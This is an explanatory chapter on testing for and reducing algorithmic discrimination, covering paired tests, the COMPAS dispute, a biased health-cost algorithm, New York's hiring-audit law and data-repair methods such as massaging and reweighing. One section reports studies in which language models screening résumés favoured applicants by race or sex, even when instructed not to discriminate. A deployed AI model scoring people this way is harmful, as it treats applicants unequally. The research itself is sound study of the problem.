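### Paired applications

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development pioneered paired tests in the 1970s to study how home sellers and landlords treated minorities. *Testing discrimination in practice* describes a famous version for jobs, in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered advertisements with invented résumés. The résumés in a pair were identical except that one had a typically white name, such as Emily or Greg, and the other a typically black one, such as Lakisha or Jamal. Résumés with white names received 50% more callbacks, the same advantage as eight more years of experience. By 2016 Bertrand and Esther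 Duflo could list 30 such studies from 15 countries. The studies showed widespread discrimination against ethnic minorities, although journals are less likely to publish a study that finds no effect.

Because the tester chooses the names, a hidden difference in qualifications cannot explain the gap. It is less clear what employers inferred from the names. Some may have taken Lakisha as a sign of a poorer background, or preferred familiar names. Others may not have noticed the name, in which case the effect on those who did was larger than 50%. Like the twin test, a paired test misses redlining if both applicants give the same address.

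A program is easier to test than an employer because a tester can submit thousands of pairs of applications. In a case that Chien and colleagues list as settled, the EEOC alleged that recruiting software at the tutoring company iTutor rejected women over 55 and men over 60. Two applications that differed only in date of birth would expose a rule like that.

Testers can also submit cases whose answers they already know. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru did this with three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female. The programs misclassified darker-skinned women between 20.8% and 34.7% of the time, more often than they did any other group. Testers don't need to match the photographs in pairs, because this kind of test measures how well the product works for each group of users.

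### Logged decisions and later outcomes

Many systems do not take applications from strangers, so the tester needs the system's log, with the information it received, its decisions and each person's group. The methods for past records apply here, and so do their weaknesses. For example, one well-known study of parole hearings found that favourable rulings fell from about 65% to nearly zero before each of the judges' food breaks and recovered afterwards. A follow-up found that prisoners without a lawyer, who lose more often, came last in each session, so the order of cases may explain some of the drop that many people attributed to the judges' hunger.

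If the log also records what happened to people later, the tester can compare decisions with results. In lending, the outcome test compares default rates between groups of approved borrowers. If the women default less often than the men, the bank may have held women to a higher standard, but the difference in default rates alone doesn't prove it.

A difference in default rates between two groups of approved borrowers does not prove that the bank held them to different standards. Suppose a bank approves everyone whose risk of default is below 20%. Of 100 women it approves, 80 have a risk of 5% and 20 have a risk of 15%. Of 100 men, 20 have a risk of 5% and 80 have a risk of 15%. About seven women and 13 men will default, although the bank applied the same rule to both. Statisticians call this problem infra-marginality. The default rates are averages that include many people far from the cut-off,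 but only people close to it can show where it lies. The threshold test uses other information about the applicants to estimate each group's cut-off, but the estimate depends on a statistical model of how risk varies within the groups.

There is also no record of whether the people the bank refused would have repaid, so even the bank cannot compute its true-positive rate. It could estimate this rate by approving a random sample of the people it would normally refuse, but this is expensive, and in other settings, such as bail, it may be unethical.

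| Test | What the tester needs | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired applications | A way to submit invented cases | Whether the system responds to a signal of group membership | Misses any proxy that is the same for both applicants |
| Cases with known answers | A way to submit cases, and the correct answers | Error rates for each group | The cases may not resemble those of real users |
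| Logged decisions | Inputs, decisions and groups | Gaps in acceptance rates, with or without adjustment for other attributes | Differences that the log omits |
| Later outcomes | Decisions, groups and results | Precision for each group, and sometimes error rates | Infra-marginality, and no results for people refused |

### When nobody recorded the group

A paired test doesn't need a record of people's sex or race, because the tester chooses which sex or race to signal, but tests that use logs do. Chien and colleagues list missing group data as one of five problems on which investigators need more help from researchers.

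One option is to estimate the attribute. American analysts often estimate race from surname and address, starting with the racial mix of people with that surname and adjusting for the mix of the neighbourhood. The method tends to miss black people who live in mostly white areas. If they get loans more easily than other black applicants, the method can overstate the racial gap in lending.

When only some people leave a demographic question blank, an analyst can calculate how much the missing answers could change the result. Suppose a screening tool advances 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, which gives an impact ratio of 0.84. Another 60 applicants did not state their sex, and the tool advanced 20 of them. An auditor who leaves these 60 out is assuming that they resemble the other applicants. If all 60 were women, the ratio would be 0.78, just below the four-fifths threshold. If the 20 who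 advanced were men and the other 40 were women, it would be 0.51. If the 20 were women and the 40 were men, it would be 1.45, which means that women advanced at a higher rate than men.

### The COMPAS dispute

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how the news organisation, working from outside, compared the predictions of COMPAS, the program that estimates the risk of reoffending, with outcomes. Reporters used Florida's open-records law to get the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County from 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 whom officials had scored before trial. They then searched court records for later arrests, matching people by name and date of birth. In a sample of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong. For race, they used the sheriff's classification.

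COMPAS gives scores from 1 to 10, and ProPublica counted 5 and above as "higher risk". ProPublica believed it had two years of follow-up for 7,214 people, including 3,696 black and 2,454 white defendants.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, rearrested | 1,369 | 505 |
| Lower risk, rearrested | 532 | 461 |
| Higher risk, not rearrested | 805 | 349 |
| Lower risk, not rearrested | 990 | 1,139 |

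In the hiring example, a positive prediction got someone a job. Here it marks a defendant as dangerous, so a false positive is the error that harms them.

| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (rearrested, of all defendants) | 1,901/3,696 = 51% | 966/2,454 = 39% |
| False-positive rate | 805/1,795 = 45% | 349/1,488 = 23% |
| False-negative rate (lower risk, of those rearrested) | 532/1,901 = 28% | 461/966 = 48% |
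| Precision | 1,369/2,174 = 63% | 505/854 = 59% |
| Accuracy | 2,359/3,696 = 64% | 1,644/2,454 = 67% |

ProPublica stressed the error rates. Among people who were not later arrested, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled higher-risk, and three times as likely when the reporters counted only scores of 8 and above. The vendor, Northpointe, measured how often people labelled higher-risk were later arrested. The rate was 63% for black defendants and 59% for white defendants, so the label meant much the same for both groups and, if anything, understated the risk for black defendants. Both sides' calculations were correct, but the groups' base rates of arrest differed so much that no imperfect score could have fully satisfied both measures.

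ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* misinterprets likelihood ratios, which divide the true-positive rate by the false-positive rate. The ratio is 1.61 for black defendants and 2.23 for white ones, and ProPublica took this to mean that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a black one. But a likelihood ratio measures only how much the higher-score label multiplies the initial odds. For black defendants, the odds of rearrest rise from 1.06 to 1.70, a probability of 63%. For white defendants, they rise from 0.65 to 1.45, a probability of 59%. The label is more informative about white defendants, but those who receive it are still less likely to be rearrested than black defendants who do.

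The file also had an error that neither side noticed. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, plotted the defendants by the date of their score. Records ended in early April 2016, so nobody scored after 1 April 2014 could have had two full years of follow-up. ProPublica had dropped such people if they had no new arrest but kept 998 who had been rearrested. Removing these 998 cuts the overall rearrest rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. Precision falls to 55% for black defendants and 49% for white defendants, so about half of the higher-risk labels were wrong. The false-positive rates do not change, because they count only people who were not rearrested, and the false-negative rates barely move, so the dispute remains.

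A harder problem is that the file records arrests, not crimes. If police are less likely to catch white offenders, some of the 349 white defendants counted as false alarms did reoffend, so the true precision for white defendants is higher than 59% and the vendor's defence is weaker than it looks.

Infra-marginality limits the other side's case. Even if a system estimated each person's risk perfectly and used one cut-off for everybody, it would produce more false positives in a group with more people above the cut-off. The gap between 45% and 23% therefore does not prove that COMPAS treated equally risky people differently. It does show which group its mistakes harmed more, and a court can reasonably care about that whatever the cause.

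### A health-care program that predicted cost

The target in COMPAS was at least close to what the courts wanted to know. In 2019 Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a program that predicted the wrong target, a flaw that comparing its predictions with that target could not reveal. American health systems used the program to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems apply tools of this type to about 200 million people a year.

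The researchers had far better access than ProPublica. A large teaching hospital gave them the program's inputs, scores and target, along with the patients' medical records. They compared 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically considered patients for the scheme if their scores were in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

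At the score that led to automatic selection, black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia than white patients with the same scores. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker black patients below it until the patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the proportion of selected patients who were black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

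The program did not use race. It predicted how much each patient would cost the following year, and did so about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, for example, black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so the program scored them as if they were healthier. All the patients had insurance, so the researchers suggest other reasons for the lower spending, including transport, work and child care, distrust of doctors, and doctors' own prejudice.

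The scoring system would have passed most of the usual tests. Two patients with identical claims would get the same score whatever their race, and comparing the scores with the recorded target would reveal little wrong. The bias appeared only when somebody compared the scores with a different measure of what the scheme was meant to achieve.

To see how much the target mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the hospital's data in the same way but with different targets. When they predicted total cost, 14.1% of the patients in the top 3% were black. When they predicted the number of active chronic conditions, 26.7% were. That is still well below the simulation's 46.5%, partly because the simulation used patients' actual health, which can't be known in advance. Both models were reasonably good at finding sick patients. The second was somewhat worse at finding costly ones, since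 the patients it selected accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the first. According to PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow-up care in hospitals is racially biased*, retraining on health data cut the bias by 84%, as measured by the number of chronic conditions among black patients that the scores failed to reflect.

Doctors corrected little of this. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the scheme. Picking people at random from those with the same scores would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the most predicted illness would have given 29.2%.

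The choice of inputs can worsen the effects of a bad target. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines this problem in the same case. For instance, including distance from a clinic might improve a prediction of cost, because people who live far away see doctors less. But it would also move those people down the list even though they are no healthier.

### Language models that screen applicants

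Language models have made paired tests very easy to run, since a researcher can have a model judge the same résumé under hundreds of names. The results so far differ on which groups benefit.

In 2024 Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested three models that turn text into lists of numbers and rank résumés by how closely they match a job description. The models significantly favoured white-associated names in 85.1% of tests and female-associated names in only 11.1%. These figures measure how often a preference appeared, not how large it was.

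In a 2025 study, Jiafu An, Difang Huang, Chen Lin and Mingzhu Tai asked five chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to score about 361,000 invented résumés. Women got higher scores than similarly qualified men, but black men got lower ones. The differences were small and would change a candidate's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points.

Also in 2025, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks made the task more realistic by adding a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the best candidates. The chat models they tested then favoured black applicants over white ones and women over men, with differences in interview rates of up to 12%. Telling the models not to discriminate, which had worked in simpler tests, did not solve the problem.

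These studies used different models and gave them different tasks, so all three could be right. But an employer can't learn from any of them which group its own tool favors, particularly as newer models have replaced the ones tested. An employer's system also includes its own instructions and cut-offs, and usually a person who decides whom to call.

The way researchers report such tests adds to the uncertainty. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, reviewed evaluations of hiring tools and found that only one of 21 common metrics could express a probability. Three-quarters of the results had no estimate of how much they might vary. Such estimates matter most when a result is near a threshold. If a tool's impact ratio averages 0.85 across jobs with a standard deviation of 0.05, it will fall below 0.80 in about 16% of jobs. With the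 same average and a standard deviation of 0.10, it will fall below 0.80 in about 31%.

### Detection under the law

New York City was among the first places to make employers test their hiring software. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces Local Law 144, explains in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that the law forbids employers to use an automated tool for hiring or promotion without a bias audit and notice to the people it assesses. The audit must be less than a year old, and the employer must publish a summary of it.

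The required test compares logged decisions. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes the calculation. For a tool that selects people, the auditor reports the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex and racial group. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

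The median can be a bad guide to what happens to applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 52 men and 48 women score above the median. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.92, which is close to parity. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 14 of them are men, the ratio of interview rates is 0.43, but the published audit would not show this.

Gerchick and colleagues searched for audits for more than a year and found 116, in 44 reports. These covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry estimate suggests that more than 98% of those companies use software to manage job applications. Most audits showed no breach of the four-fifths rule, but many tools could have breached it if applicants with missing sex or race data were counted.

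The small number of published audits does not prove that employers are breaking New York City's Local Law 144. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and Consumer Reports' *New Research* notes that companies decide for themselves whether theirs qualify. A firm may not need an audit if its managers can claim to give other factors more weight than the tool's output. Wright and colleagues chose the title *Null Compliance* (2024) because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has ignored the law or falls outside it.

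The city has not done much better at telling the two apart. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller judged DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that the city checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 at the same companies. When the auditors made 12 test calls to complain about a hiring tool, operators sent only three to the right place. The Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says DCWP had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI. Applicants also cannot complain about a tool they do not know about. DCWP has agreed to adopt most of the audit's recommendations, according to DCI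 Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

Illinois has gone further by regulating the result. Since 1 January 2026, its Human Rights Act has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice when they use AI in these decisions (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

Lawsuits are another way to get evidence, because a court can order a company to hand over records it would not give a researcher. Chien and colleagues found 15 American lawsuits and other enforcement actions over algorithmic discrimination by May 2025, in areas from tenant screening to insurance claims. Several ended in settlements, which can change a system without a court deciding how to measure discrimination. Meta, for example, agreed in 2022 to stop using race and sex to target housing advertisements, and paid a penalty of $115,054,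 the most the Fair Housing Act allowed.

*Mobley v. Workday* could settle more. Derek Mobley says Workday's screening software, which many employers use, discriminated against him and other applicants by race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal court in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, which would make a software vendor legally responsible for its customers' rejections. In May 2025 the court allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective age discrimination claim. The court did not decide in either ruling whether the software discriminates.

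The federal government has meanwhile been withdrawing from this kind of case. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, and the EEOC's proposal to rescind the guidelines behind the four-fifths rule follows the same policy. Workers can still sue over disparate impact in employment because Congress wrote it into the Civil Rights Act in 1991, but without a federal investigator they must find the disparity themselves.

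## Removing discrimination from the training data

A firm that finds a disparity in its hiring records may still want to train a model on them, because it often has no better data. Pre-processing methods change the records before training so that the algorithm has less disparity to learn. In *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, Kamiran and Calders (2012) reason that a model trained on data without discrimination will probably discriminate less too. The firm can then use any learning algorithm and switch to another later without cleaning the records again. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), a survey, lists 123 publications on pre-processing methods.

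The simplest change is to delete the protected attribute, which sometimes helps. Kamiran and Calders trained decision trees, models that reach a decision through a series of simple tests, with and without the column for sex. On Dutch census data about who had a prestigious job, deleting the column cut the model score from 0.35 to 0.18. On American census data about who earned more than $50,000, the score stayed at about 0.17. The American data also records whether someone is a husband or a wife, which is an obvious proxy for sex.

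### Massaging

Massaging changes some of the recorded outcomes. In the hiring example, the firm's 60 hires and 140 rejections are the labels, the outcomes that the algorithm learns to predict. Kamiran and Calders relabel some rejected women as hired and the same number of hired men as rejected. The total number of hires stays the same, which matters to a firm with a fixed number of jobs. The number of pairs to change is:

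M = mean difference × women × men / all applicants = 0.20 × 100 × 100 / 200 = 10

Ten changes in each group raise the women's recorded hires from 20 to 30 and lower the men's from 40 to 30, so both acceptance rates become 30%.

To choose the ten pairs, the analyst trains a model on the original records to estimate each applicant's chance of being hired, then relabels the ten rejected women with the highest estimates as hired and the ten hired men with the lowest as rejected. These are the borderline cases, so changing them should reduce accuracy the least. Luong, Ruggieri and Turini, who developed situation testing from records, proposed instead to relabel the people it flags until similar people have similar labels. Kamiran and Calders think this is probably better legally, but they are unsure whether a model trained on the result would be free of discrimination.

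Massaging can make the labels more or less accurate, depending on where the bias lies. Suppose the estimates rank qualified applicants above unqualified ones within each sex. The ten promoted women are then all among the 15 qualified women the firm rejected. The ten demoted men are the five unqualified men it hired and five of the qualified men it hired. If we treat the labels as a record of who was qualified, massaging reduces the number of wrong labels from 40 to 30.

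The firm that made no errors hired exactly the 30 qualified women and 50 qualified men. Its mean difference is also 0.20, so massaging again changes ten pairs, but this time it turns ten unqualified women into hires and ten qualified men into rejections, which makes 10% of the labels false. Choosing different people to relabel would not avoid this. Kamiran and Calders prove that if the labels are correct and the number of hires is fixed, the smallest possible loss of accuracy is 2 × the share of women × the share of men × the reduction in the mean difference. Here that is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10.

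They accept this drawback in some cases. Their first reason for cleaning data is that past decisions may have been prejudiced. Another is that records may be inconsistent, as when one interviewer diagnoses anxiety more readily than colleagues in other regions. But they also include cases where the labels are correct. A bank may be unable to observe whether a borrower's family would help with the mortgage after a job loss, but may find that ethnicity predicts it. Using ethnicity would make the bank's forecasts more accurate, but it would be illegal. Massaging this data means knowingly recording some people who repaid as defaulters, and some defaulters as having repaid, to train a model that the bank may lawfully use.

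European lawyers face a similar question about where the bias lies. The EU's Court of Justice is strict about positive action (measures that favour a disadvantaged group). In *Kalanke*, it ruled against automatically choosing a woman over an equally qualified man. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2024) argues that correcting biased measurements often prevents discrimination rather than favouring anyone, and so shouldn't have to meet the same standard. It cites the dating app Breeze, which asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights whether it could adjust its program to recommend dark-skinned and non-Dutch users as often as others. The institute answered that this was not preferential treatment and that Breeze was obliged to act. On this argument, a firm that massages its data is in a stronger legal position if it can show that its labels were wrong.

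Closing one gap can widen another. Kamiran and Calders illustrate massaging with ten applicants, of whom four of five men and two of five women were hired. Changing one man's label to rejected and one woman's to hired makes the rates for men and women equal. But the man was the only non-native hired, and the woman is a native, so the data goes from showing five of six natives and one of four non-natives hired to showing all six natives and no non-natives hired. With so few people, rounding also matters. In an example in *Pre-processing Algorithms*, a textbook chapter, the formula gives 1.4 pairs to change. Rounding up to two lowers the rate for citizens from 5/6 to 3/6 and raises the rate for non-citizens from 1/4 to 3/4, so the gap then favours non-citizens.

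Massaging the whole file also removes differences that may have a good reason. Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders, in *Handling Conditional Discrimination*, criticised earlier methods for this and developed a local version that compares only people with the same value of the explanatory attribute. Among applicants with degrees, the firm hired 14 of 40 women and 36 of 60 men, so the formula gives six pairs, and both rates become 50%. Applicants without degrees need no changes, since the firm hired 10% of each sex. The file then shows 26 women and 34 men hired in total. The remaining gap of 0.08 is close to the 0.075 that the earlier calculation attributed to degrees.

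### Reweighing

Kamiran and Calders call massaging "rather intrusive", and offer reweighing as a gentler method. It leaves every label as it is and changes how much each record counts in training. The weight for each combination of group and label is:

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label)

The numerator is the share of records that would have this combination if sex and hiring were unrelated, and the denominator is the actual share. For hired women, the weight is 0.5 × 0.3 / 0.1 = 1.5.

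| | Records | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women hired | 20 | 1.5 | 30 |
| Women rejected | 80 | 0.875 | 70 |
| Men hired | 40 | 0.75 | 30 |
| Men rejected | 60 | 1.17 | 70 |

Both weighted acceptance rates are 30 / 100, or 30%. During training, a mistake about a hired woman now counts twice as much as a mistake about a hired man, which pushes the algorithm towards a rule that fits the hired women.

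*BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of standard descriptions of such methods, points out that reweighing works only if the learning algorithm can use weights. For algorithms that can't, Kamiran and Calders copy some records at random and drop others until the file has the totals in the last column. They also tried choosing borderline records instead of random ones. In the hiring example, this means dropping the ten rejected women who look most employable and copying the ten weakest women among those hired. The effect is close to that of massaging, without making any label false. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020), another survey, warns that reweighing can make models less stable and the process less transparent.

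Reweighing gives every rejected woman the same weight, so it doesn't separate the unfair rejections from the fair ones. The 15 qualified women the firm rejected remain in the file as examples of people to reject, each counting for slightly less. Reweighing changes no labels, so it doesn't correct wrong ones. If the labels are accurate, leaving them alone is an advantage, because the file still contains only true outcomes, though in the wrong proportions.

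Both methods balance the file as a whole, but a model trained on it may still produce a disparity. Suppose a firm had 100 male and 100 female applicants. Half of the women had taken a career break, and the firm rejected all of them. It hired 40% of the remaining women and 40% of the men, none of whom had taken a break. A model that uses only the career-break column will give people with a break no chance of being hired and everyone else a 40% chance, which averages 20% for women and 40% for men. Reweighing lowers the chance for people without a break to 38%, so the averages become 19% and 38%. Massaging doesn't change the model's predictions. It promotes ten women without a break, since they rank highest, and demotes ten men, so the hiring rate among people without a break is still 40%.

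The effect also depends on the learning algorithm. Kamiran and Calders found that massaging reduced discrimination more with unstable algorithms, such as decision trees, whose models change a lot when a few records change. The altered labels have less effect on a more stable algorithm, just as noise would. A firm that switches algorithms therefore has to measure its model score again, even with the same cleaned data.

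### Repairing the other attributes

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, left the labels alone and changed the other attributes. They reasoned that if nobody can tell women from men by those attributes, no rule based only on them can treat the two groups very differently.

To certify a file, a tester trains a model to guess each person's sex from the other columns. The tester then averages the share of women and the share of men it gets wrong. This is the balanced error rate, and it is 0.5 for blind guessing. The link with hiring is that a hiring decision can itself serve as a guess. If we guess "man" for everyone the firm hired and "woman" for everyone it rejected, we are wrong about 20% of the women and 60% of the men, so the balanced error rate is 0.40. If the firm had hired only 25% of the men, it would have just met the four-fifths rule,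 and the rate would be (0.20 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.475. In general, if a rule accepts a share β of the protected group and breaks the four-fifths rule, its balanced error rate is below:

1/2 − β/8

The tester therefore certifies the file if even the best available guesses have a higher error rate than this.

A model trained on a certified file can still have a disparate impact, contrary to what Feldman and colleagues conclude, because the threshold depends on β and a later employer may be more selective. Suppose β is 0.20 and the best guesses have an error rate of 0.485, so the file passes. An employer who accepts 2% of the women and 5% of the men also has a balanced error rate of 0.485. The certificate doesn't rule out these decisions, although their impact ratio is 0.40. To rule them out, the tester would have to use the lowest acceptance rate that anyone might choose, but as β approaches zero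 the threshold approaches 0.5, which almost no real file could exceed. The certificate also assumes that nobody will find a better way to guess.

If the file fails, Feldman and colleagues repair it by giving the same value to people who hold the same rank within their own groups. That value is the median of the groups' values at that rank, or the midpoint if there are two groups. In their invented example, women's test scores average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men's average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's average, so both get 625. After the repair, both groups average 475. Everyone keeps their place within their own group, so an employer can still pick the strongest women and the strongest men.

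The repair is reasonable if the test is biased, so that a man with 500 is as able as a woman with 750, but if the test measures ability correctly, the repair hides a real difference. The labels don't change, but they fit the repaired scores less well, because people with the same repaired score may have had very different chances of being hired.

A model trained on one repaired column cannot recover sex from it, whatever the algorithm. The protection is weaker with several columns because Feldman and colleagues repair each one separately. If experience and test scores rise together among women but not among men, the two columns combined still carry information about sex. *Through the Data Management Lens* (2021) notes that the method's implementation must also repair the scores of new applicants, so the employer has to know each applicant's sex when deciding. This is a serious obstacle in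 American hiring because the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust employment test results by race or sex.

A full repair can make predictions much less accurate, so Feldman and colleagues also allow a partial one, which moves each value only some of the way. A half repair changes the man's 500 to 562.5 and the woman's 750 to 687.5. They measured the loss in balanced accuracy, which is one minus the balanced error rate in predicting the labels. On the American census data, a full repair for sex reduced it from about 74% to 72%. On the German credit data, a full repair for age reduced it from about 72% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. For a bank with data like the German file, only a partial repair would leave the data useful for prediction. The method also needs values that can be put in order, so the researchers first dropped columns such as occupation.

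### Learned fair representations

Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, replaced the columns altogether. Their program describes each person by similarity to a small set of invented typical people, called prototypes. If v_k is the position of prototype k and d is a measure of distance, the probability of matching person x to that prototype is:

P(k | x) = exp(−d(x, v_k)) / Σ exp(−d(x, v_j))

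The sum covers all the prototypes. With two prototypes at distances 1 and 2, the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. The program adjusts the mapping to balance three aims. Women and men should match each prototype equally often, the new description should keep as much of the original information as possible, and it should still predict the recorded outcomes.

How well this works against later models depends on what they receive. Suppose the program uses these probabilities to draw one prototype at random for each person and passes on only that prototype. If the first aim is fully met, no later model can distinguish women from men, although two identical applicants may get different prototypes and so different decisions. If the program passes on the probabilities themselves, a later model can still treat women and men differently even when their averages are equal. Say every woman has a probability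 of 0.4 for the first prototype, while half of the men have 0.8 and the other half have 0. The average is 0.4 for both sexes, but a rule that accepts everyone above 0.5 accepts half of the men and no women.

Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, consider an organisation that shares data without knowing how others will use it. They train a representation of the data against an adversary, a second model that tries to recover the protected attribute. By changing the adversary's objective, they can aim for statistical parity, equalised odds or equal opportunity. But *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) warns that a later user with a more powerful model may recover the protected attribute even if the adversary could not.

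One response is to limit how much information the representation carries about the protected attribute. *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes* proves that this amount, measured as mutual information, puts an upper limit on the gap in acceptance rates under any decision rule. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) seeks a similar limit that holds with high probability for every later task and model.

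Even a perfect guarantee of this kind covers only the gap between the groups named in advance. If managers were prejudiced against mothers, a later model trained on their decisions could still rank mothers below other women while accepting women and men at equal rates. Because the representation must hide everything that distinguishes the groups, it also obscures legitimate differences, such as the larger share of men with degrees in the hiring example.

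### Evolved weights and correlation tuning

Reweighing uses the same formula whatever the model. Saini, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*, searched for better weights with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm starts with 20 random sets of weights, trains a model with each, and keeps the sets that give the best combinations of performance and fairness. It then mixes and slightly alters those sets, and repeats the process for 50 generations. As in reweighing, everyone with the same group and label gets the same weight.

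They compared evolved weights with Kamiran and Calders's weights and with equal weights on 11 datasets. The table shows the number of datasets on which the evolved weights were significantly better than both.

| Performance measure | Fairness measure: acceptance rates | Fairness measure: false-negative rates |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 10 | 2 |
| Quality of ranking | 7 | 5 |

Kamiran and Calders's weights were not significantly better than equal weights on either fairness measure. But the comparison put them at a disadvantage, because Saini and colleagues scored each method by the range and quality of the trade-offs it offered. The genetic algorithm tried up to 1,000 different sets of weights, while Kamiran and Calders's formula gives only one, which Saini and colleagues ran 1,000 times with different random seeds.

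They also show that a search can improve the score without helping anyone. In a toy example with six people, a model accepts nobody in group A and three of the four people in group B. After reweighing, it still accepts nobody in group A and accepts only one person in group B. The gap in acceptance rates falls from 0.75 to 0.25, and the accuracy is unchanged.

Xiao, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical*, changed the record of who belongs to which group, the one thing the other methods leave alone. Their method, correlation tuning, recodes some hired men as women until sex and hiring are uncorrelated in the file. In the hiring example, recoding about 14 men gives 34 hires among 114 "women" and 26 among 86 "men", or about 30% each. The labels and all the other columns stay the same. A second version searches for the number of people to recode that best balances performance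 and fairness.

Xiao and colleagues tested both versions on ten tasks with six types of model:

| Average change | Fixed formula | Search |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate of the protected group | +17% | +15% |
| Mean difference | −57% | −47% |
| Gap in true-positive rates | −41% | −51% |

Accuracy hardly changed. In one case, a logistic regression on the American census data correctly identified only 18% of the high-earning women. With the search version, it identified 36%, and its overall accuracy fell from 82% to 81%.

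The method also avoided the side effect seen in the ten-applicant example. When Xiao and colleagues reduced bias by sex or race with two other methods, which add invented records, the mean difference for the untreated attribute roughly doubled. Correlation tuning changed it by less than 1%.

But correlation tuning works only if the model uses the protected attribute to make decisions about people. Recoding changes only the sex column, so a firm that deleted this column before training would get the same model as if it had never recoded anyone. The method therefore conflicts with Žliobaitė's compromise, under which the finished model does not use sex.

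## Building the constraint into training

A firm that uses in-processing leaves its hiring records as they are and has the learning algorithm minimise

error + λ × mean difference

instead of error alone. The number λ is the price of disparity, and the firm chooses it.

The firm that hires every qualified applicant and nobody else makes no errors and has a mean difference of 0.20, so its total is 0.20λ. As with massaging, a rule that closes the gap has an error of at least 0.10, so it gives a lower total only if λ is above 0.5. Even then, the total is the same whether the rule hires 20 unqualified women, rejects 20 qualified men or does some of each.

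Other methods minimise error on condition that the mean difference stays below a set limit, instead of penalising the difference. A tighter limit has much the same effect as a larger penalty.

### What the price does to an ideal model

Suppose a model has access to each applicant's sex and the true probability p that the applicant is qualified. Accepting the applicant is a mistake with probability 1 − p, and rejecting them is a mistake with probability p. Without a penalty for violating the constraint, the model makes the fewest mistakes by accepting everyone whose p is above 1/2.

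Now add the price. Let N be the number of applicants and α the share who are men, the favoured group. Accepting one more man raises the men's acceptance rate by 1/(αN), which adds λ/(αN) to the total. One mistake adds 1/N. Accepting a man therefore costs an extra λ/α of a mistake, and accepting a woman saves λ/(1 − α). The model should accept a man if (1 − p) + λ/α is less than p, and a woman if (1 − p) − λ/(1 − α) is less than p. Solving for p gives two cut-offs:

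- men: 1/2 + λ/(2α)
- women: 1/2 − λ/(2(1 − α))

With equal numbers of men and women and a penalty of 0.1, the cut-offs are 0.6 for men and 0.4 for women. If 80% of the applicants are men, the cut-offs fall to 0.56 for men and 0.25 for women. The women's cut-off falls further because each woman accepted now changes the women's rate by more. The formulas hold only while men have the higher acceptance rate. Once the rates are equal, moving the cut-offs further would open a gap in the other direction.

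In this case, in-processing amounts to setting a separate cut-off for each group, which the firm could also do after training. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, prove more generally that for many measures of fairness, the rules with the best trade-offs are separate cut-offs, whether the designer intervenes before, during or after training. The proof applies to one measure at a time, so it does not cover equalised odds.

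The best rule can also be perverse. Wilms and Heitz simulated a decision that harms people if it is wrong, such as giving a harsh treatment to someone without the disease. They looked for the rule that made the average benefit more equal between two groups with the least loss to the decision-maker. When the inequality allowed was below a certain level, the best rule for one group accepted everyone under a cut-off and excluded the people most likely to benefit.

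### Penalties and limits

A real learning algorithm has no access to anyone's true probability, and many cannot use the mean difference directly. Researchers have therefore built the constraint into training in several ways.

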